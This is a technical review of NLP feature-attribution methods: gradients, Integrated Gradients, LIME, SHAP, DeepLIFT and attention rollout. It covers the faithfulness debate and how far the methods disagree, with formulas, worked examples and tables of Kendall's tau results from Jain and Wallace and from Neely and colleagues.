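# Disagreement between attribution methods in NLP and the lack of a ground-truth explanation

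## What is an attribution, and when is it faithful?

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model by scoring each part of the input. In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, the parts are words or pieces of words, and each score represents how much that part mattered to the output. Researchers have proposed many such methods, and two of them often rank the words differently for the same output of the same model. Nobody has an independent list of correct scores to check these rankings against.

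Suppose that a sentiment classifier reads the film review "slow but lovely film" and labels it positive. An attribution for that decision could look like this (the review and the numbers are hypothetical):

| slow | but | lovely | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

A word gets a positive score if it pushed the output towards "positive" and a negative score if it pushed the output away from it. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with darker colour behind more influential words. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) define these methods in much the same way, as functions that take a text of n tokens and return n numbers. They add that people often read the numbers causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring word to alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scoring one.

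*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a real example of how such a list can be useful. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. But the scores for one post put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure, but finding it through the scores is useful only if they accurately reflect what the model relied on.

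### From text to output

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and successive layers combine and transform these vectors. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials. With logits of 2.4 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is about 0.88.

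In the formulas that follow, $x$ is the text, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $e$ is all the embeddings together, and $f$ is the output to be explained, usually the logit or probability of one class. The choice of class matters when the model is wrong, because scores for the correct label and scores for the predicted label then explain different outputs.

### Methods that use gradients

The plain gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to a token's embedding. Since an embedding has many dimensions the derivative is itself a vector, and a common way to reduce it to one number is to take its length (its norm):

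$$s_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} f(e) \right\rVert$$

A word's score is the norm of the gradient of the output with respect to the word's embedding, which measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in that embedding. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the idea from computer vision and plotted the absolute value of the derivative for every dimension of every word. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) interprets the high-scoring words as those that need the least change to change the class score the most. Because a norm is never negative, the score does not show whether a word counted for or against the class.

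Gradient × input keeps the sign. It is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

$$s_i = e_i^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} f(e)$$

Gradient × input, the dot product of a token's embedding and the output's gradient with respect to it, estimates by linear extrapolation how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this makes the zero vector an implicit point of comparison. Method names can mislead, because *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) combines each method's per-dimension scores by taking their dot product with the embedding, so its "vanilla gradient" is arithmetically gradient × input.

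Integrated Gradients makes the point of comparison explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $b$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. They move all the embeddings together from the baseline to their actual values, collect the gradient at every point on the way, and multiply the average gradient by the distance covered:

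$$s_i = (e_i - b_i)^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\bigl(b + \alpha\,(e - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The result measures each token's share of the change in output between baseline and input. The shares add up exactly to $f(e) - f(b)$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by comparing the total of the shares with $f(e) - f(b)$, but this doesn't test the choice of baseline, because completeness holds for any baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they concede that no valid text has an all-zero embedding.

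### Methods that remove tokens

Leave-one-out needs no calculus. It runs the model once on the full text and once on the text without token $i$:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

This is the change in output when only that token is removed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative version, the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label divided by the original log-likelihood. Some of their scores were negative, meaning the classifier did better without the word. One of the most extreme was "revelatory", at −0.90, in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance.

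LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, removes many words at once. It makes a large number of copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. The weights of the linear model are the scores:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w^{\top} z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

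Here $z$ is a masked copy, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which words it retains, and $D$ is a distance. Copies closer to the original get more weight, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. LIME thus measures the typical effect of a word's presence across texts near the input. The user also caps the number of words that may have a non-zero weight in the linear explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

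The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. In an attribution the players are the $n$ tokens, $N$ is the set of all of them, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the tokens can be added. For the phrase "not good", for example, the logit for "positive" might be 0 with no words, −0.5 with "not" alone, 2 with "good" alone and −2 with both. If "not" comes first, it contributes −0.5 and "good" then contributes −1.5. If "good" comes first, it contributes 2 and "not" then contributes −4. The averages are −2.25 for "not" and 0.25 for "good", which add up to the full phrase's logit of −2.

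Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this idea its present standing under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered all attributions that take the form of a constant plus one term per feature, and asked for three properties:

- the terms and the constant sum to the model's output (local accuracy);
- a feature that is absent gets zero (missingness);
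- if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its score does not fall (consistency).

Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties. But the proof takes $v$ as fixed, and as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, the choice of $v$ stays open. Choosing $v$ means deciding what the model receives in place of a missing word. Lundberg and Lee use the expected output given the features that are present. They approximate this expectation by assuming that features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not, and sometimes also that the model is linear.

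A text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, and computing exact Shapley values means running the model on each one, so a second approximation is needed. Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, samples subsets and fits a linear regression as LIME does, but with weights that make the solution converge on the Shapley values. These weights favour copies of the text that keep nearly all of the words or nearly none. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several other estimators, some of which work only for particular kinds of model. A "SHAP score" in a published table is therefore an estimate of a quantity that depends on the choice of $v$.

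An attribution method is additive if its scores sum to the model's output minus a reference output. For sentiment classification, *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the output for an empty string as an example of a reference output. The four scores for "slow but lovely film" sum to 1.7. If they are additive and explain the logit of 2.4, the reference output must be 0.7.

### Methods that read the network's internal values

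DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), the method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, compares two runs of the network, one on the input and one on a reference input. Every neuron then has a difference between its actual and its reference activation. The method starts from the difference at the output and hands it back layer by layer. At each step it uses a multiplier, the contribution of a neuron's difference divided by that difference, and for a simple non-linear unit with input $u$ and output $y$ the multiplier is just $\Delta y / \Delta u$. Multipliers chain together across layers much as derivatives do. With $m_i$ for the chained multipliers from token $i$'s embedding to the output, and $b$ now for the reference input, the score is

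$$s_i = m_i^{\top}(e_i - b_i), \qquad \sum_i s_i = f(e) - f(b)$$

DeepLIFT uses a set of rules to assign each token a share of the difference between the output and its reference value. These scores can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input and showed that DeepLIFT's scores differ between them.

Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer builds a new vector for every position by mixing the vectors of other positions. The weights of the mixture are

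$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\bigl(q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d}\bigr)}{\sum_{m} \exp\bigl(q_i^{\top} k_m / \sqrt{d}\bigr)}$$

where the model computes the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, from positions $i$ and $j$. To score the words of a review, one reads off the weights at the position whose final vector feeds the classifier. They measure how much each token's vector goes into that one mixture. A layer has several such mixtures side by side, called heads, and a model has many layers, so there are a great many sets of weights to choose from. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an early warning about older recurrent networks that also hold attention, where a token can influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state as well. Attention alone leaves those routes out.

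Attention rollout is an attempt to follow the weights through the whole model. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, observed that each layer also passes a position's own vector straight on, through what engineers call a residual connection, and that attention weights by themselves ignore this. Rollout averages the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies across the $L$ layers:

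$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses this version. *GMAR* (2025) omits the halves, which multiplies every score by the same constant and doesn't change the ranking. The row of $R$ for the classifying position estimates how much of each input token reaches that position, assuming that attention and residual connections are the only channels. The formula doesn't refer to the output, as *AtMan* (2023) notes about rollout. The film review therefore gets the same scores for "positive" as for "negative".

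### Faithfulness and plausibility

Anyone who has a network's files can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but none of those numbers is defined as the importance of "lovely". In a linear model, the output is a sum with one term per word, and those terms can serve as the attribution. In a deep network, each vector above the first layer or so already mixes several tokens, and non-linear functions act on the mixture, so no term in the calculation belongs to a single word. Measuring what "lovely" contributed therefore means comparing the output with what it would have been if the word had been changed, and the weights do not determine which change to use. The word could be deleted or replaced with a padding token, a different adjective or a vector of zeros.

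Empirical testing does not help much either. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between errors in the model, errors in the attribution method, and artefacts from perturbing the data.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece whose vocabulary much of the field has adopted, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If human readers instead listed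 the words they would have relied on, the list would be perfectly plausible but have no connection to the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human-provided correct labels, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. An explanation that makes its users more successful is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasoning.

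When an attribution looks wrong, either the model reasons strangely or the method misrepresents it. Li, Chen and colleagues met this problem in 2015 with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For a simple recurrent network, the gradients put all the emphasis on the second clause and none on "I hate the movie". But the network labelled the full sentence very negative and confidently labelled the second clause alone positive, so the negative label must have come from the first clause. Li, Chen and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution. This example covers one sentence and one small model, and in most cases it is harder to tell whether the model or the method is at fault.

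Readers may misinterpret even faithful scores. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences with random scores displayed as colours and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Although the colours directly showed the answer, word length affected the ratings, and participants rated short words as less important than their colours indicated. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed this effect.

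Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Researchers had mostly treated it as a yes-or-no property and looked for counter-examples, which they always found. Some assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Others assumed that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg think this search is unproductive because an explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so it must fail to match the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

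The argument against the binary standard seems right, but it shows only that some inputs will go wrong. A degree of faithfulness would have to express how many go wrong and how badly. A scale also needs a definition of faithfulness to measure against. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition as a challenge to the field, and four years later Lyu and colleagues reported that there was still no consistent one. Researchers define faithfulness ad hoc, through whichever test they run, and the tests rest on contestable premises. For example, DeepLIFT's different scores for two equivalent networks count as a failure if equal predictions imply equal reasoning. Lyu and colleagues reject that premise. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list through entirely different steps, and a faithful account of one would be false of the other.

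### Comparing two rankings

Whatever the correct ranking may be, it is at least possible to measure how far two methods are from each other. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of tokens and asks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in opposite orders and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

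Ranked by the absolute value of their scores, the four tokens in the film review are ordered *lovely*, *slow*, *but*, *film*. If a second method ranks them *lovely*, *slow*, *film*, *but*, the two rankings agree on five of the six token pairs, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Ranking the first method's scores by signed value instead gives *lovely*, *but*, *film*, *slow*. This agrees with the original ranking on only four pairs, so τ drops to 0.33 even though the method is the same.

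Kendall's τ treats all pairs alike, so swapping the two most important words lowers it as much as swapping the two least important. This is one reason why some researchers also count how many of the top-k tokens two methods share, and why *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) uses a weighted variant of τ. A weak correlation can also be statistically significant in a long document but not in a short one. Jain and Wallace (2019) noted this effect in *Attention is not Explanation*, when they used τ to compare attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores.

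## Why were methods judged by their agreement with each other?

Kendall's τ and similar measures became a way of grading attribution methods during a dispute over attention weights. By 2019 nearly every NLP model contained an attention mechanism, and researchers commonly displayed its weights as heatmaps to explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of the assumption that highly weighted words are responsible for the output. They had no ground-truth explanation to compare the weights with, so they reasoned that if the assumption held, attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

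### The correlation test

Most of the models in the test used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden vector $h_t$ for each position $t$. The attention mechanism gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output depends only on the weighted sum of the hidden vectors:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr)$$

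Here $\theta$ is a set of learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. These models have a single set of attention weights, so nobody has to choose among heads and layers.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other scores for each word. For the gradient score, they differentiated the output with respect to the indicator that marks which word is at position $t$. By the chain rule, what they call the gradient is the absolute value of gradient × input. Their leave-one-out score is the distance between the output probabilities with and without the word. Both scores suit a comparison with attention weights because, like those weights, they are never negative.

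They also held the attention weights fixed while taking gradients. Changing a word can affect the output through both the hidden vectors and the attention weights, but their gradient covers only the hidden vectors. They wanted to know how the output responds to a small change in a word when its attention weight stays as shown in the heatmap. This issue does not arise with leave-one-out, because the model computes new weights for the shortened text.

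The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between attention weights and the other scores. For datasets with several classes or subtasks, it gives the range of means across them.

| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
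| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
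| bAbI (questions about short stories) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.4 means that attention and gradients put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, where τ is 0.1, they put 55% in the same order.

The last column comes from a much simpler model, in which each $h_t$ depends only on the word at position $t$. Its correlations on the binary classification tasks range from 0.65 to 0.81. Jain and Wallace expected this and suspected that the recurrent network was the problem. In that network, each hidden vector can carry information from every word in the text, but the heatmap assigns that vector's weight to a single word.

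The algebra supports their diagnosis, but it also shows that the high figures are partly built in. With attention held fixed in the averaging model, a word can reach the output only through its own hidden vector, so

$$g_t \;\propto\; \alpha_t \,\bigl|\, e_t^{\top} \nabla_{e_t} (\theta \cdot h_t) \,\bigr|$$

The gradient score $g_t$ is the attention weight multiplied by a factor specific to that word, so rankings by gradient and by attention tend to correlate. In the BiLSTM, each word affects all the hidden vectors, so its gradient score combines the attention weights of every position. The contrast between the two encoders therefore helps to locate where attention goes wrong, but it is not independent evidence that gradients are right.

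Jain and Wallace also checked how well gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other in the BiLSTM. Leave-one-out correlated more strongly with gradients than with attention, by over 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception. Gradients also agreed better with leave-one-out than with attention, by about 0.25.

Jain and Wallace's second experiment changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same output. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that this detaches the weights from the network that computes them. They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, and the weights still diverged from the originals, though less.

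### The argument behind the test

Written out as premises, the case from correlation is as follows:

1. Gradients and leave-one-out are meaningful measures of a word's importance.
2. A faithful attribution must correlate with them.
3. Attention weights do not correlate with them, or only weakly.

It follows that attention weights are not a faithful attribution.

Jain and Wallace said, more cautiously, that gradients and leave-one-out measures have a "clear intrinsic (to the model) semantics", without claiming that they are ideal or should count as "ground truth". That is, a derivative or a change in output is a definite fact about the model, whether or not it should be called "importance". They added that people can find such facts hard to interpret in a non-linear network, and that it is subjective how strong the correlation "should" be. They concluded that poor agreement with several such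 measures ought to make practitioners hesitate.

### Does attention really fail to correlate?

Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote a rebuttal of the paper, but they called its correlation experiments convincing and criticized the second experiment instead. One of their results is still relevant to the correlations. When they retrained the classifiers with equal attention on every position, some performed almost as well as before. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. On Diabetes it fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the classifiers barely need attention on them.

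Leaving those datasets out removes the most striking number in the table, the 0.1 for 20 Newsgroups. But on the four datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter kept, the mean correlation between attention and gradients is still only 0.37 to 0.47. How much a model needs attention on a dataset also doesn't predict the correlation very well, since models hardly need it on AG News, where the values are similar to those for Diabetes.

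The choice of Kendall's τ makes a larger difference. Suppose two methods agree on the most important of ten words and order the other nine independently of each other. They will agree on the order of all nine pairs that include the top word and, on average, half of the other 36, so the expected τ is 0.2. For a text of $n$ words it is $2/n$, which is about 0.02 for a typical 20 Newsgroups post of 115 tokens, so two methods could rank the same word first in every post and still appear unrelated.

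Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, called τ misleading for this reason and used Pearson correlation instead. Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the scores, so a few words with very large scores can dominate it. For an ordinary LSTM with attention, they found a mean correlation between attention and gradients of 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.71 on SST. Their LSTM reads in one direction only, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.1 is not due to the statistic alone. But a reader who saw only these two Pearson figures would hardly conclude that attention and gradients disagree. The mean correlation was much lower on two other datasets, at 0.19 on a set of paired questions from Quora and 0.16 on the second bAbI task.

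Jain and Wallace anticipated the problem of noise among unimportant words, and replied that it should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was clearly higher than attention's correlation with either. This reply works only if the ranking of unimportant words is noise for every method. Gradients and leave-one-out may well agree about unimportant words because they measure similar things, while attention agrees with them only about the important ones. Jain and Wallace allowed that agreement might be strong among the top-k words, but saw no obvious way to choose k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) still described that choice as an open question.

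How much attention explains may also depend on the task. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, reports work by Vashishth and colleagues suggesting that attention explains little when the input is a single text. When the model has to relate two texts, as in translation or inference, altering the attention weights makes it perform much worse, and the weights seem to correlate with importance measures. The results in the table don't fit this pattern neatly. Answering a question about a passage involves two texts, yet the CNN and bAbI correlations are lower than those for most of the single-text tasks.

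The evidence for the third premise is therefore weaker than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests. When all the words in an input are ranked by importance, attention in a recurrent network agrees poorly with gradients and leave-one-out. Agreement on the few highest-ranked words varies with the dataset and the statistic used to measure it.

### Are gradients and leave-one-out meaningful measures?

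Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make the fullest case for preferring purpose-built attribution methods. They observe that papers in the debate usually address which input words mattered most to a prediction, and are usually meant for model developers, who care more about faithfulness than plausibility. Gradient-based and occlusion-based methods are designed to identify those words. They typically follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight reflects only one step, where the vectors may already mix information from several words. Gradients are also easy to compute, requiring one line of code and a single backward pass, so convenience is not a reason to prefer attention.

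Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers grade attention against gradients, and ask why they don't just use the gradients. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend attention with the correlation test, because a perfect result would show only that attention reproduces a ranking that gradients already provide with little computation.

But a method can cover the whole computation and still not measure a word's importance. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any particular method. They acknowledge that some methods give unintuitive results or violate reasonable axioms, and that deleting a word can change the output merely because the resulting text is unlike anything in the training data. They also distinguish a model's sensitivity to a change in a word, which the plain gradient measures, from the word's actual effect on the prediction, which gradient × input is meant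 to measure. Their argument about the whole computation does not fully apply to the gradients that Jain and Wallace used, which left out the route through the attention weights.

The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out offers less support than it seems to. Gradient × input is roughly a linear approximation of what leave-one-out measures, so the two would correlate even if neither matched what people mean by importance. Disagreement with both methods is stronger evidence against attention than disagreement with one, but the two methods are not independent checks.

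Bibal and colleagues give two reasons for continuing to study attention anyway. Models learn attention weights to improve performance, so it would be useful if the same weights could also explain the models, and the dispute has prompted attempts to make attention more faithful. They also report that researchers generally evaluate the faithfulness of attention with gradient-based techniques or LIME "as a ground truth", although several studies show that these methods can mislead. Jain and Wallace had explicitly declined to treat their measures as ground truth. Bibal and colleagues regard the evaluation of faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

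### Must a faithful method correlate with them?

Two accurate measurements of the same quantity must agree. Judging attention by its agreement with gradients assumes that gradients accurately measure the intended quantity. If the gradient ranking had a correlation of only 0.5 with the correct ranking, a perfectly faithful method would score 0.5 against gradients, while a copy of the gradients, errors included, would score 1. Without a ground-truth explanation, nobody knows how accurate the gradient ranking is, so there is no principled score that a good method should reach. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) identifies the hidden assumption in such comparisons, which is that one method is nearly ideal.

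Wiegreffe and Pinter argued against the second experiment that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding another set of weights does not discredit the original set. The same argument applies to comparisons with gradients, because if one prediction can have several good explanations, a good explanation may rank words differently from gradients. They did not draw this consequence, and Bibal and colleagues record that both 2019 papers accepted consistency with other methods as a requirement. The original exchange therefore left this requirement largely unexamined, although it was the premise that most needed defending.

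Wiegreffe and Pinter added a test that involves no other attribution method. They imposed a trained LSTM's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the IMDB reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.905 with the LSTM's. For Diabetes, the figures were 0.404, 0.699 and 0.753. The LSTM's weights clearly contain information about which words are useful for the task. But faithfulness concerns what the LSTM itself relied on, and a second network's success with the same weights is only indirect evidence of that.

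### Higher agreement as evidence of better attention

Jain and Wallace had used low agreement as a warning. Other researchers soon began presenting higher agreement as a sign of improvement. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) named this practice "agreement as evaluation" in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*.

Mohankumar and colleagues suggested that attention weights might fail to explain an LSTM's predictions because its hidden vectors tend to point in similar directions, so almost any set of weights produces nearly the same weighted sum. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden vectors and their mean, and trained a "Diversity LSTM" with an added penalty on conicity. On SST, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20 and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%.

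They reported, as part of their evidence that the new attention weights were more faithful, that the Pearson correlation with gradients rose by 64.84% on average. This figure is an average of relative increases, and two very low starting points inflate it. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on the second bAbI task and from 0.19 to 0.58 on the Quora questions. The plain mean over all 14 datasets and subtasks rose from 0.54 to 0.76, which is still a large change. On SNLI the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

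The Diversity LSTM differs from the ordinary LSTM in its gradients as well as its attention weights. Higher agreement could mean that its attention is more faithful, or that the model is simple enough for many methods to produce similar results, as with the averaging encoder. Mohankumar and colleagues also had evidence besides agreement. For example, they found that erasing hidden vectors in order of attention changed the Diversity LSTM's decision sooner than the ordinary LSTM's.

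Abnar and Zuidema relied more heavily on agreement when they introduced attention rollout and a second method, attention flow. Attention flow treats the attention weights between layers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum that could flow between an input token and the position that feeds the classifier. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared each method with gradients and with "blank-out", a form of leave-one-out that replaces a token with an unknown-word symbol. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation that ranges from −1 to 1.

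| Final-layer scores | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69 against blank-out, almost as high as either new method, so the choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of method.

Abnar and Zuidema had picked the task because it gives a clear expectation about which word the model should rely on, such as "key" rather than "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets". They used this expectation only to discuss individual examples, not to compute a score. In one sentence that the model classified correctly, both new methods gave relatively high weight to the subject, "article", but also to the distracting noun "systems". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised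 the evaluation for lacking a benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the model.

Bibal and colleagues apply similar reasoning to mathematical results. They cite Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof that attention weights are not Shapley values and treat it as consistent with Jain and Wallace. Because the same work shows that attention flows are Shapley values, they suggest that attention used in this way might provide explanations. Both inferences use Shapley values as the standard, just as the correlation test uses gradients.

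By 2022, correlation with gradients had become a goal in itself. *GlobEnc* (2022) scored ways of tracing information through BERT, a widely used transformer, by their Spearman correlation with gradient-based saliency. On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, rollout with plain attention weights scored −0.11, while a version that accounts for vector lengths scored 0.44. *GlobEnc* interprets the gap as confirming that vector lengths matter. Including them does bring the ranking closer to the gradient ranking, but this is evidence of faithfulness only if the gradient ranking is itself faithful.

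Agreement with gradients is hardest to interpret when it is low for every method. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences from SST-2. Final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2. They called rollout and flow slightly better, but with correlations this low, the gradients could just as easily be wrong as the attention-based methods.

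## How far do methods disagree on the same model?

Neely and colleagues compared purpose-built attribution methods with each other as well as with attention. If those methods had largely agreed, their consensus could have served as a reference for attention in the correlation test. The methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes Grad-SHAP as combining gradients from several points between a baseline and the input.

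### The same methods on two models

Neely and colleagues trained a BiLSTM like the one Jain and Wallace used and fine-tuned DistilBERT. The BiLSTM had 12.6 million parameters and DistilBERT had 67 million. Of their five datasets, SST-2 and IMDb consist of single texts, while SNLI, MNLI and Quora consist of pairs. MNLI has the same task as SNLI, and the Quora task is to classify whether two questions are duplicates.

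For each dataset, they trained three copies of each model from different random seeds and explained 500 randomly chosen test examples per copy. LIME fitted its linear model to 1,000 masked versions of each text, and the methods that need a baseline used the padding token as that baseline. They used raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. They ranked all the tokens in each text under each method, computed Kendall's τ for every pair of methods, and averaged over the texts. Spearman and Pearson correlations gave similar results.

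The table shows the lowest and highest mean τ across the datasets in each group.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, all five datasets | BiLSTM, single texts | BiLSTM, text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.65–0.81 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45–0.60 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.22–0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.25–0.50 |
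| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.21–0.33 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00–0.15 | 0.47–0.59 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05–0.19 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.01–0.26 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.13–0.25 | 0.14–0.25 | 0.09–0.32 |

On DistilBERT, only the two pairs in which one method builds on the other reach even moderate agreement. None of the other 13 pairs has a mean τ above 0.29 on any dataset, and their overall average is 0.13. Two methods with a τ of 0.13 put only about 57% of token pairs in the same order.

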